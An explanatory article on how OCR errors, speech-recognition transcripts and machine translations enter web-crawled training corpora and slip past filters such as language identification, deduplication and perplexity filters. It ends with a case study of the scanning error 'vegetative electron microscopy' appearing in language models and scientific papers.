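# How OCR errors, machine translations and automatic transcripts in web crawls affect language models

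## Three kinds of machine error and how they enter training data

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They learn to do this from very large collections of text, mostly gathered from the web. Some of that text was produced by software. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns images of pages into text, automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text, and machine translation (MT) turns text in one language into text in another. Each starts from something a person wrote or said, and the output is wrong where it misrepresents that original. Such errors are common, and they go online with the rest of the text.

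### Learning from the next token

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Course slides from Vassar College (2025) describe how the model predicts the next word at each position in a corpus (a body of text), while gradient descent reduces its error through many small numerical adjustments. Nobody has to label the answers, because the correct next word is whichever word occurs in the text. As a result, the model can also learn errors in the text. If a badly scanned newspaper has "tbe" where the printer set "the", then "tbe" is the correct answer at that position, and training makes it more probable.

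Models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. An English word averages about five letters or 1.3 tokens, according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Common words are usually a single token, while a misspelling tends to break into several.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N words or tokens, Singh (2024), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, defines it as

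PP = P(w₁ … w_N)^(−1/N),

where P is the probability the model gives to the whole sequence. Perplexity is roughly the number of continuations the model is choosing among at each step. A model that gives every actual next token a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20. Garbled text scores high because nothing in it is easy to guess. A false but fluent sentence can score low, since perplexity tracks predictability and has no connection to truth.

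### From a web page to a training corpus

Most open training corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A foundation of the same name adds a new crawl about once a month, and it put the November 2026 crawl at 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes uncompressed. *FLUX* (2026), which describes one data pipeline, lists three main file types in each crawl: raw pages with their HTML code, plain text extracted from those pages, and metadata. The extracted text is much smaller than the raw files. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives compressed sizes of 5.69 tebibytes for the text and 82.68 for the raw files.

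Corpus builders often extract the text from the raw pages themselves to control what they keep, then sort it by language. In *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers almost 100 crawls, about 40% of documents were classified as English, and the text for every other language came from the remaining 60%.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a language model whose developers began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. Simple filters, including one that kept only English, left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. The developers then scored the documents for quality and balanced them by topic. In the end, 3.15 billion web documents contributed to the final mix, about one in eighty of those at the start. None of these steps tests specifically for OCR, ASR or MT, so a damaged page is removed only if it breaks a rule written for another purpose.

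Machine-read text also enters training data more directly, when developers run OCR themselves. The Olmo 3 developers did this with academic PDFs they had crawled, and these documents supply 805 billion tokens, or 13.6% of the training mix. That share counts all the machine-read text, not just the errors in it. The developers threw out any document in which their OCR tool failed on more than one page in 250.

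### What each system gets wrong

An OCR system finds the blocks and lines of text in a page image and converts them to characters. It can confuse characters that look alike. *A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) lists t and l, I and 1, O and 0, and a and u. The software also puts spaces inside words, runs separate words together, and turns stains into strings of random characters.

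Layout errors can do more damage than any of these. When a page has several columns, the software may read straight across them. *The Character Error Vector* (2026) describes a test in which the software had drawn one text box over several columns. The most advanced recogniser returned the right words, correctly spelled, in an order that made them useless. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) is a corpus of 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Its makers ran four simple tests for odd character patterns, which flagged 1.83% of words in the scanned books and 0.26% in a clean transcribed collection. They took the difference, 1.57%, as the real rate of corruption. When they read a sample by hand, though, they also found that collapsed page layout mattered far more than scattered misread letters. Tests on single words cannot detect layout errors.

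Newer OCR makes fewer mistakes, but they are harder to spot. *Error Patterns in Historical OCR* (Vesalainen, Mäkelä and colleagues, 2026) compared a dedicated OCR model with a general vision-language model, which handles both images and text, on about 10,000 lines of historical English print. The vision-language model got 0.60% of characters wrong, compared with 1.05% for the dedicated model. But where the print was unclear, it sometimes substituted a plausible word that a spell-checker would not catch, as when "rigorously enforced" became "merely enforced".

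Speech recognisers have worked more like this for some time. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a typical system cuts the sound into short frames, one every 10 milliseconds. One network, the encoder, turns the frames into a numerical summary. A second, the decoder, writes the transcript token by token, using that summary and what it has already written. The decoder is in effect a language model with sound as an extra input. Accuracy depends heavily on the recording. Their textbook's rough figures for 2023–24 are 1.4% of words wrong on clean audiobooks, 25.5% at dinner parties recorded with distant microphones, and about 50% for Bengali.

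Many transcripts also lack punctuation or capitals. This is common enough that people who build speech corpora filter out machine transcripts by discarding text that is all in one case. During its development, Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, tended to add guesses at who was speaking, nearly always wrong, because many of its training transcripts included speakers' names.

Whisper also writes text when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites tests in which one version produced words for 40.3% of recordings without speech, often stock phrases from subtitles. Whisper can also get stuck repeating its own output, which *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) calls looping.

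Machine translation commonly uses the same encoder-decoder design, but its input is a sentence in another language instead of sound. Its output usually looks clean. Typical faults are choosing the wrong sense of a word, carrying over the source's sentence structure, and using a narrower vocabulary. Research reviewed in *Automatic Classification of Human Translation and Machine Translation* (2021) found that human translations contained twice as many changes of word order as machine translations, and that neural MT used less varied words. One explanation is that the systems favour words that were frequent in their training data. These findings concern older systems. A narrow vocabulary also does not prove that a machine translated the text, because earlier work cited in *Lost in Translation* (2019) found that human translators simplify too.

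### One sentence through all three

The sentence below and its damaged versions are invented to illustrate typical errors. For the translations, suppose the sentence was first written in German, as "Frau Thorne verließ mittags die Bank am Fluss". The German word "Bank" can mean a bench or a financial bank.

| Version | Text | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | Mrs. Thorne left the bench by the river at noon. | 0% |
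| OCR | Mrs. Thome lefl the bench by the ri ver at noon. | 40% |
| ASR | mrs thorn left the bench by the river at noon thanks for watching | 40% |
| MT, wrong | Mrs. Thorne left the bank by the river at noon. | 10% |
| Another correct translation | At noon Mrs. Thorne left the riverside bench. | 80% |

An error rate counts the substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) needed to turn the output into the correct text, and divides by the length N of the correct text:

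error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

The character error rate measures errors per character of the correct text, and the word error rate measures errors per word. Either can exceed 100% because a system can insert any amount of extra text.

In the OCR version, "rn" has become "m" (one substitution and one deletion), a "t" has become an "l", and a space has appeared inside "river". That makes four edits in 48 characters, a character error rate of 8.3%. The word error rate is much higher, at four edits in ten words, or 40%, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. *OCR Error Post-Correction with LLMs in Historical Documents* (Kanerva, Ledins and colleagues, 2025) reports average error rates of 7% for characters and 22% for words across some 300,000 scanned pages of eighteenth-century books. In its samples, text with a 4% error rate is readable, with "picture" spelled "pi&ure", while text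 at 19% is mostly unreadable.

The ASR version also has a 40% error rate if case and punctuation are ignored, with one misheard name and three invented words. Counting case and punctuation raises the rate to 60%. Even when the two versions have the same error rate, their errors differ, because a reader can easily correct "lefl" but cannot tell from the text that nobody said "thanks for watching". If the clip had been silent throughout, the correct transcript would have had no words, and the formula would divide by zero.

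The mistranslation has the lowest error rate of the damaged versions, yet it is the only one that gets Mrs. Thorne's location wrong. The other translation is correct but has an error rate of 80%. Error rate measures how far a text is from one reference wording. This makes sense for a page or a recording, which has one correct wording, but a sentence has many good translations, and some of them differ more from the reference than a bad one does. Perplexity would not reveal the mistake either, because "left the bank by the river" is ordinary English.

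### Random noise and systematic error

What a model learns from an error depends a good deal on whether the error is random, following no pattern, or systematic, recurring in the same context. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026), which concerns numerical data extracted from scientific papers, explains the difference in terms of voting. If several papers report the same quantity and OCR garbles one of them, the correct values outnumber the wrong one. But if every paper repeats the same mistake, no purely statistical check can separate it from the truth.

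Something similar should hold for next-token prediction. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) describes a noisy corpus as a mixture in which a share α of the data is noise and the rest is clean:

P(mixed) = (1 − α) · P(clean) + α · P(noise).

Random errors spread their share of the probability over a huge number of possible continuations, so each gets little, while an error that always takes the same form gives its whole share to one wrong continuation. If a scanner turned "Thorne" into "Thome" in a fifth of a newspaper's issues, a model that matched its training data would write "Thome" about a fifth of the time in that context.

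Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested the contrast on small models trained from scratch. Each mathematical problem in the main corpora appeared twice, once solved correctly and once incorrectly. In one corpus the errors were random, and in another they followed one false rule per problem type. Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution the error generator could produce. A model that only copied the frequencies in its data would give the correct solution a probability of 50%.

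Models with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) assigned 59.0% to the correct answer against random errors and 48.8% against the false rule. The second figure shows no preference once answer length is taken into account. When the same models wrote their own solutions, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with the false rule got 35.5% right. Models of up to about 3 billion parameters showed a similar gap in probabilities.

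The advantage over random errors is modest, and in the main corpus it disappeared in models below 86 million parameters. The truth did have an advantage over one false rule of a different design, but Krestnikov could not establish why. The problems are also synthetic and very different from web text, although a check on Wikipedia paragraphs in which every "Paris" became "Tokyo" also found no resistance to a consistent swap. The experiment supports only the limited conclusion that a small error that always takes the same form may affect a model more than a larger amount of scattered damage.

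OCR, ASR and MT errors do not fit neatly into the two classes. When OCR reads a stain as a string of symbols, the error is close to random noise. But research that Vesalainen and colleagues review found that OCR errors mostly follow recurring patterns, since the same typeface tends to cause the same misreading. The text that Whisper invents during silence is systematic too. These errors can also spread, because other recognisers learn from Whisper's transcripts, as *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) points out. A translation system that picks the wrong sense of a word will probably pick it again in similar sentences on every page it translates.

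The error rate of a batch of machine-made text is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a language model. It matters more how much of the text there is, whether a filter can detect it, and how training on it changes a model's behaviour. The last is the hardest to determine, because it requires training models with and without the text, and some of the available experiments used speech recognisers or translation systems, so their results can be applied to language models only by inference.

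## Patent pages in the C4 corpus and what general web filters detect

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web text that Google researchers built from the April 2019 crawl of Common Crawl and used to train the language model T5. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), one of the first detailed audits of C4, Dodge, Sap and colleagues ranked the websites in the corpus by number of tokens. The largest was patents.google.com, ahead of Wikipedia and every newspaper.

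Patent offices usually require applications in a particular language, such as Japanese in Japan. Google Patents machine-translates a patent into English if it has no English text for it, and the crawler collected these translations along with everything else. To estimate how many there were, the auditors counted the patents by the office that received them. Adding up their counts gives three groups:

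| Language the office requires | Patents in C4 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English (US, Canada, Australia, UK) | 73,635 | 81.2% |
| One other language (Japan, China, South Korea, Germany, Taiwan, France, Mexico, Sweden) | 9,588 | 10.6% |
| Several or various (European Patent Office, World Intellectual Property Organization, 48 smaller offices) | 7,448 | 8.2% |

Dodge and colleagues reported that more than ten percent of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, which matches the middle row. They called this an upper bound on the number of translations, because applicants can submit their own English version. But the figure leaves out the last row, and one of their examples, a scanned patent originally in German, came from the World Intellectual Property Organization. With that row included, the share of translated patents could be as high as about 19%.

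Many older patents were paper documents, so their text comes from OCR, and for some foreign patents the OCR output was then machine-translated. If the OCR software misreads the German word "Rand" (edge) as "Band" (strap), the translation will mention a strap in a correctly spelled, grammatical sentence, and nothing in the English text will point to a scanning error. The audit does not report how many patents were scanned. *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (2022) later summarised the audit as finding that a "significant percentage" of the patent text was machine-translated, scanned or both. That is vaguer than the audit's count for translation and goes beyond what it measured for OCR.

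The patents still made up only about one in 4,000 documents in C4, and the site ranked first by tokens because patents are long. Dodge and colleagues did not test how the patents affected models trained on the corpus.

The patents had also passed heavy filtering. Even without its list of banned words, C4's rules cut the English part of the crawl from 1.4 trillion tokens to 198 billion. They dropped every line that had fewer than three words or did not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. They also dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages that a language identifier gave less than a 0.99 probability of being English. A translated patent easily passes these filters because it is in English and consists of long sentences that end in full stops.

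Newer pipelines have more stages, but their developers have rarely measured how each stage treats OCR text, transcripts or translations. The effects mostly have to be inferred from how each stage works.

### Language identification

A language identifier predicts which language a page is in, usually from short sequences of characters, and gives a confidence score. FineWeb, a widely used English corpus, and Dolma 3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, both use a threshold of 0.65 for English. *FineWeb2*, which covers other languages, sets a separate threshold for each:

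threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − σ)),

where the median and the standard deviation σ describe the scores of all the pages assigned to that language. In other words, the threshold is one standard deviation below the median, but never below 0.3 or above 0.9.

A language identifier's confidence often falls as text gets noisier, so filtering by language probably removes the worst OCR. The identifier in FineWeb2 also has special labels for common kinds of noise. Lightly damaged text should pass because most of its letter sequences are still normal. Transcripts and machine translations should also pass because they are in the language that the identifier detects.

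*HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a more tolerant approach. The corpus has some 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, and its pipeline converts text to lower case and removes digits and symbols before identifying the language. This handles unconventional spelling better, but it also discards the stray symbols that might have indicated a bad scan.

A language filter can give a high confidence score to a page that makes no sense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a page in FineWeb that came from Nepenthes, a tool that traps web crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages. The text was generated by a Markov chain, which picks each word at random from those that tend to follow the words before it. It includes the phrase "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population". The language filter rated the page as English with a confidence of 0.985.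 But a reproduction of FineWeb's full pipeline let through only 3.0% of the archived maze pages. OCR errors and mistranslations are different faults, but the example shows that a language score depends little on meaning.

### Rules about lines, words and repetition

The next filters are simple rules about the form of a page. C4's rule on line endings removes every line of a raw caption transcript that has no punctuation. If the captions are punctuated, the rule removes nothing, however many words the speech recogniser got wrong. Caption corpora have their own rules for this problem.

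The rule's effect on OCR text depends on the file's line breaks, regardless of how accurate the spelling is. If the file keeps the line breaks of the printed page, most lines end mid-sentence and the rule deletes them. It removes very little if the software has joined the lines into paragraphs. Machine translations normally keep the punctuation of the original, so they pass.

Other rules check the words on a page. Many pipelines use a set that DeepMind wrote for its language model Gopher, which includes limits on average word length and a minimum number of stop words, very common words such as "the" and "of". *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) lists the rules in Dolma 3, which include limits on document length, word length, repetition and the ratio of symbols to words, and a minimum of two English stop words per page. Heavily garbled OCR will break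 some of these rules because it contains word fragments and stray symbols. But the stop-word rule alone is very weak. The damaged sentence "Mrs. Thome lefl the bench by the ri ver at noon" contains enough stop words for a whole document to pass.

Good thresholds vary by language, since Chinese words have fewer characters than English ones and German words have more. The FineWeb2 developers trained 207 small models to compare ways of setting them. For one group of rules, the best method was to set each threshold so that it would remove 10% of a reference text, usually Wikipedia. The filter is therefore only as good as the reference text. In some languages the reference text, particularly Wikipedia, contained so much English that English words ended up among the stop words, which the developers had to deal with separately. A Wikipedia full of machine translations could similarly distort the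 thresholds, and the problem would be harder to notice.

Repetition rules remove pages in which the same lines or phrases make up too much of the text. They should catch a transcript in which Whisper repeated a phrase over and over, and perhaps a scanned book whose running header appears on every page. They will not catch a single "thanks for watching" that Whisper added to a transcript but nobody said, and they have no particular effect on machine translations.

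### Deduplication

Deduplication removes near-identical documents. It treats damaged text differently from clean text, although nobody designed it to. FineWeb2 uses a common method called MinHash, which compares documents by their overlapping runs of five words. For each document, it computes 112 numerical fingerprints from these runs and sorts them into 14 buckets of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints match in at least one bucket. If J is the number of five-word runs found in both documents divided by the number found in either, the probability of this is

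P(match) = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴.

One misread word spoils up to five runs. If a share w of the words in a scanned copy is wrong, and the errors are scattered evenly, then a share r = (1 − w)⁵ of the runs survives, and comparing the scan with a perfect copy gives J = r / (2 − r). The chance of a match then falls very quickly:

| Words wrong in the scan | J | Chance of a match with a clean copy |
|---|---|---|
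| 1% | 0.91 | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 0.63 | 30% |
| 22% | 0.17 | about 1 in 100,000 |

The last row uses the average word error rate that Kanerva and colleagues reported for eighteenth-century books. At that rate, deduplication would treat ten bad scans of one book as different books and keep them all, but it would reduce ten clean copies to one. It can therefore raise the proportion of damaged text. Real errors cluster on bad pages, so the figures will differ, but the effect should be in the same direction.

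Some pipelines are stricter about what counts as a duplicate. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text, including several libraries of scanned books. Its pipeline treats two documents as duplicates if they share more than 90% of their 20-word runs. On the same assumption of scattered errors, a scan with 1% of its words wrong shares only 82% of these runs with a clean copy, so the pipeline would keep both.

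Translations also get past deduplication because FineWeb2 looks for duplicates within each language, so one page machine-translated into 30 languages counts as 30 documents. FineWeb2 also records how many copies of each document it found and later repeats some documents up to ten times, depending on how well documents with that many copies did in the other filters. An error on a moderately popular page could therefore appear more often in the training data.

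### Likelihood and perplexity filters

A perplexity filter runs a small language model over each document and removes those the model predicts badly. A likelihood filter does the same with the scale reversed, because a low average probability per word means a high perplexity. This stage responds most directly to bad OCR.

Kandpal and colleagues used a likelihood filter specifically to remove documents with "pervasive OCR errors". Their filter relies on a unigram model, the simplest kind of language model, which gives each word a fixed probability based on how common it is and ignores the words around it. The frequencies come from the Trillion Word Corpus. A document's score can be written as

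score = (1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ),

where N is the number of words and p(wᵢ) is the frequency of the i-th word. The filter removed documents that scored −20 or lower. The paper does not say whether this is an average per word, but it can hardly be a total, because almost any complete sentence would then fail.

The example below applies the formula to part of the sentence about Mrs. Thorne, using invented but plausible word frequencies. "The" accounts for 5% of words, "river" and "bank" for one in 10,000 each, and "lefl" for one in a trillion, as if it occurred once in the Trillion Word Corpus.

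| Text | Score of each word | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: left the bench by the river | −8.1, −3.0, −10.8, −5.3, −3.0, −9.2 | −6.6 | 710 |
| OCR: lefl the bench by the ri ver | −27.6, −3.0, −10.8, −5.3, −3.0, −13.8, −13.8 | −11.1 | 63,000 |
| MT: left the bank by the river | −8.1, −3.0, −9.2, −5.3, −3.0, −9.2 | −6.3 | 550 |

The OCR version has by far the worst score, because "lefl" almost never occurs and the fragments of "river" are rare. The mistranslation scores slightly better than the correct sentence, because "bank" is a more common word than "bench".

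A perplexity filter therefore gives better scores to text with the frequent words that translation systems tend to choose. A more advanced model that also uses context would give the OCR text an even worse score, because a garbled word makes the words after it harder to predict, but the mistranslation would still pass. Researchers have found lower perplexity in sentences that exist in many languages on the web, many of which are probably machine translations.

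Even the OCR version averages −11.1, well above the cut-off of −20. If normal words average −6.6 and unknown words −27.6, a document fails only when more than about 64% of its words are unknown. A book with 22% of its words wrong would score about −11 and pass. These figures depend on the invented frequencies, but they suggest that the filter removes only text in which most words are unrecognizable and keeps ordinary bad OCR.

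The published counts are consistent with this. The Library of Congress books lost 5% of their documents during filtering, and a collection of books from before 1929 lost 9%. Both also went through a toxicity filter and some clean-up of standard phrases, so the likelihood filter removed at most these shares. The developers applied the same cut-off to US patents, Project Gutenberg and the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a collection of old works on natural history. The Biodiversity Heritage Library lost 64% of its documents, but it also went through language and length filters, so the cause is unclear. A unigram model would give a poor score even to a perfectly scanned list of Latin plant names.

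A unigram model also doesn't account for word order, so a page that the OCR software read straight across two columns gets the same score as one it read in the right order.

In their one language-model experiment that bears on scanned text, Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters on each of their larger sources and used the results to decide how much of each source to include in the final training mix. One pass through that mix covers only 25% of the text from the Library of Congress books, the natural history collection and the patents. This low share may partly reflect OCR errors, but these sources also differ from modern web text in age, subject and style, and the experiment did not separate these factors.

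The Common Pile also contains Whisper transcripts of about 1.1 million YouTube videos. These went through filters for language, length and toxicity, but not the likelihood filter. That filter would probably have made little difference, because when Whisper gets a word wrong, it mostly outputs another real word.

### Quality classifiers

A quality classifier is a model that learns from examples of good and bad text and then scores every document. *FLUX* says developers added this stage because simple rules can remove noise but cannot effectively remove what it calls semantically weak content, which is text that looks normal but is worth little.

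How a classifier handles machine errors depends on its training examples and its threshold. Dolma 3 uses fastText, a fast and simple text classifier that relies mainly on the words in a document. A badly garbled page will probably get a low score because it has few familiar words. A machine translation of a good encyclopaedia article will probably get a high score because its vocabulary is nearly the same as that of a good article, and one wrong word sense changes almost nothing. Thresholds vary a great deal. For the web pages in the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues set theirs at 0.0001, low enough to remove only very noisy text.

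Some newer pipelines give several scores instead of one. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that rates each document on grammar, coherence, factual accuracy and several other qualities, and has a separate filter for noisy lines such as advertisements and menus. The grammar and coherence scores should be lower for garbled scans and perhaps for raw transcripts. Of these three scores, only factual accuracy could catch a fluent mistranslation, and only if the sentence contradicts something the classifier has learned, so it would miss an error in a detail such as where someone was sitting.

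*Anti-AI in the Wild* reaches a similar conclusion about deliberately defective pages. The pipelines it reproduced did not separate these from clean pages of the same kind, and it recommends checking whether content is correct or where it came from. Checking the source would have been easy for the patents in C4, because the web address of a Google Patents page includes the patent number, which begins with a code for the office, such as CN for China. A rule based on that code could have flagged most of the likely translations without analysing the text. Another option is to avoid the web copy altogether. The Harvard patent dataset, for example, uses text taken directly from the US patent office.

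### What recent pipelines test for

The table shows which specific tests the developers of four recent corpora describe.

| Corpus | OCR errors | Automatic transcripts | Machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb2 | None | None | None |
| Dolma 3 | None for web pages; a limit on failed pages in PDFs that the developers scanned themselves | None | None |
| Common Pile | Likelihood filter on five sources | None | None |
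| HPLT 2.0 | None | None | A label, supplied as metadata |

FineWeb2, for example, tested each major stage of its pipeline by training models with and without it, and each stage improved benchmark performance. These comparisons cover all the text a stage removes or keeps, so they show that filtering works in general, but not how well it works on OCR text, captions or translations in particular.

HPLT is the exception for machine translation. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) describes a classifier that sorts web pages by register, meaning the type of text, such as news report or instructions. The classifier is a version of the multilingual model XLM-R fine-tuned on hand-labelled web pages, and one of its 25 classes is "Machine Translated". At a confidence threshold of 0.4, the classifier gave this label to 3.3% of the English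 documents in HPLT 2.0. *Register Always Matters* (2025) reports about 306 billion tokens with this label in a less heavily filtered version of the English data.

These figures depend on how well the classifier recognises translations, and it probably finds clumsy ones more easily than good ones. HPLT keeps the labelled pages and publishes the label and confidence score so that users can decide whether to exclude them. This makes some sense, because not everyone wants to exclude translations. Oepen and colleagues themselves published more than three trillion tokens of English web text that they had translated into other languages, though they warned that its use for training needs more study.

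Each document in HPLT 3.0 also has a general quality score, based on signals such as length, odd characters and mixed languages. The developers tested the scores on Spanish by training models on 100 billion tokens drawn from the bottom of the ranking, from the top, or at random. The model trained on the bottom documents was clearly worse, but the one trained on the top documents was not clearly better than the one trained on the random sample. This suggests that removing the worst text helps, and that stricter selection may bring little further benefit. The test does not show how much of the worst text consisted of machine errors.

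Language-specific pipelines add further checks. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish corpus whose developers passed the Turkish part of FineWeb2 through a second quality filter. They added a check for Turkish boilerplate and a trained quality classifier, but they list no test for translation. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak part of FineWeb2, argues that automatic checks should run every time someone rebuilds a corpus and that people who know the language must write them.

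For HPLT 3.0, native or fluent speakers read random samples in 23 languages, averaging 348 documents each, and marked text that seemed unnatural. This category included "very obvious machine translation", keyword lists written for search engines, and pages made up mostly of boilerplate. Estimates were 0–5% of documents for English, 10–21% for French and 24–30% for Czech. But one Czech reader marked 34% of documents as unnatural and another marked 1%, so the variation between languages may partly reflect differences between readers. The category also excludes less obvious machine translations, which general filters are most likely to keep and dedicated detectors try to find.

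## The scanning error "vegetative electron microscopy" in language models

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, but it would pass nearly all of these filters because its words are correctly spelled and its grammar is normal. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy (SEM), which sweeps a beam of electrons across a sample to form an image. The phrase is one of the few scanning errors that researchers have traced into the output of commercial language models, although parts of the story are less certain than press coverage suggests.

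### Two separate origins

Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two papers from the 1950s in *Bacteriological Reviews*, a journal printed in two columns. In a 1959 paper, the left column mentions the "vegetative cell wall" (a vegetative bacterium is one that is growing, as opposed to a dormant spore), directly opposite the words "electron microscopy" in the right column. Software that read straight across the page joined "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". Retraction Watch (2025), a news site about withdrawn research, had reported in February that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers, suggested the same explanation.

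The phrase appeared again in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, here probably because of translation. The Farsi words for "scanning" (*robeshi*) and "vegetative" (*royashi*) differ by a single dot in Farsi script, because the letter for "b" has one dot under it and the letter for "y" has two. A typing slip or a misread letter can turn the first word into the second, which a translation system would correctly translate as "vegetative".

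The two errors can occur independently. This coincidence may be less remarkable than Snoswell and colleagues say. A reader commenting on *Vegetative Electron Microscopy*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Hat, pointed out that both terms are so common in biology that they were bound to appear side by side across a column break somewhere.

### What the completion tests found

To test whether language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave several of them snippets of the original papers and looked at how each continued the text. The table lists their results alongside what the developers have published about each model.

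| Model | Year | Parameters | Training text | Produced the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2018 | Up to 0.34 billion | Wikipedia, books | No |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Up to 1.5 billion | Web pages linked from Reddit | No |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Up to 175 billion | Common Crawl, pages linked from Reddit, two book collections, Wikipedia | Yes, consistently |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Undisclosed | Mostly undisclosed | Yes |
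| Claude 3.5 | 2024 | Undisclosed | Mostly undisclosed | Yes |

The article's only quantitative result is in a screenshot caption and concerns gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a later OpenAI model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. According to the caption, the 17 most likely completions were all "vegetative electron microscopy", and these were 2.2 times more likely than the next prediction.

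A model's probability for a phrase is the product of its probabilities for each token in turn. The ratio of two such products shows how much more likely one continuation is than another, but not how large either probability is. A ratio of 2.2 could mean 22% against 10%, or 2.2% against 1% with the rest spread over thousands of other continuations.

It is also unclear whether the caption's factor of 2.2 applies to the 17 completions together or to each one separately. The completions presumably differed slightly, for example in capitalization or in the words that followed. If the factor applies to all of them together, the phrase had a probability of at most 69%, since the probabilities of the phrase and the runner-up cannot add up to more than 100%. If it applies to each one separately, the phrase was in total at least 37 times as likely as the runner-up. A model set to always choose the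 most probable continuation would write the phrase under either reading.

The tests are good evidence that these models had learned the phrase in the context of the old papers. Because the prompts came from those same papers, the tests are weak evidence about anything else, such as whether a model would use the phrase when asked to describe how a laboratory photographed a sample.

### Learning an error from very few examples

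A model can learn a rare error this well because its predictions depend on context. To a first approximation, it tries to match

P(next word | context) = (times the word followed that context) / (times the context occurred).

Suppose a corpus contains "scanning electron microscopy" a million times and "vegetative electron microscopy" 50 times. The real ratio is probably at least as lopsided. After a general opening such as "we examined the samples by", the wrong phrase would follow about once in 20,000 times. But a distinctive passage from the 1959 paper may occur in the corpus only in its badly scanned form, in which case the wrong phrase follows it every time.

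This case is more extreme than Krestnikov's experiment, in which every wrong solution competed with a correct one. For an obscure paper with one bad scan, the correct version may be missing altogether. The error lowers the model's average accuracy by a negligible amount, so a developer who checks only the average will not notice it.

### Was Common Crawl the source?

Snoswell and colleagues concluded by elimination that Common Crawl was the phrase's "most likely" route into the models. They compared what is known about the training data of models that produced the phrase with that of models that did not. Kevin Witzenberger, one of the three researchers, told Freethink in *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real* that the phrase appeared with GPT-3 and not in older models, "so we know kind of when this must have happened". They could make the comparison only because OpenAI had named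 Common Crawl in its paper on GPT-3.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. Besides Common Crawl, GPT-3's training data added two book collections, whose contents OpenAI did not describe, and its largest version had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2's. Larger models are better at reproducing passages that appear only a few times in their training data, so a smaller model could have failed the test even if its training data included the bad scan. BERT is also a poor comparison because its developers trained it to fill in missing words, not to continue a text.

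A stronger test would be to find the merged text in the crawls OpenAI used, or to train two otherwise identical models with and without it. Snoswell and colleagues point out that Common Crawl contains millions of gigabytes of data, so most researchers outside large companies cannot do such work.

If the phrase reached GPT-3 through Common Crawl, the source could have been the scan, the Iranian papers or both, since the crawls used to train the model ran from 2016 to 2019. GPT-3 produced the phrase in passages from the 1950s, which suggests that its training data included the scan. It would have been less likely to do so if the phrase had appeared only in modern abstracts.

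### Did models spread the phrase through the literature?

By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase, which had become more frequent in the 2020s. The story became famous through the theory that researchers used language models to write their papers and the models produced the phrase. In one version, proposed by Magazinov, a model first produced the text and an Iranian network of fraudulent authors then copied it from paper to paper. Freethink reported that the completion tests had "seemingly proven his theory right".

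The tests show only that some models could produce the phrase when prompted with the original papers. That is the first step in the theory, but most of the other evidence favours translation and copying.

The dates are one problem with attributing the phrase in these papers to language models. The papers from 2017 and 2019 came out before GPT-3. The paper that first drew attention to the phrase appeared in 2022. In November of that year, a Russian chemist flagged it on PubPeer, a site where scientists comment on published research. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that month. Researchers could have used GPT-3 or a rewriting tool before then, but far fewer did.

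According to Retraction Watch, most of the papers that Magazinov found had authors from Iran, as one would expect if the phrase came from a confusion between two Farsi words. If widely used models tended to insert the phrase into ordinary scientific writing, it should have appeared in many more than 22 papers, and in papers from all over the world.

The wording of the papers also fits a translation error. Readers of the blog Language Hat noticed that many papers put the correct abbreviation beside the wrong name, as in "the vegetative electron microscope (SEM)". This would happen if a system mistranslated the Farsi name and left the Latin letters alone. One reader added that language models favour common phrases over one-off mistakes, which matches the arithmetic above. These are blog comments, but anyone can check the papers they quote.

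Copying probably accounts for some of the rest. Retraction Watch calls the phrase a "fingerprint", an odd expression that suggests a paper came from a paper mill. Paper mills are businesses that produce fake or low-quality papers and sell places on the author list. The 2022 paper matched a Farsi advertisement for authorship posted on the messaging service Telegram.

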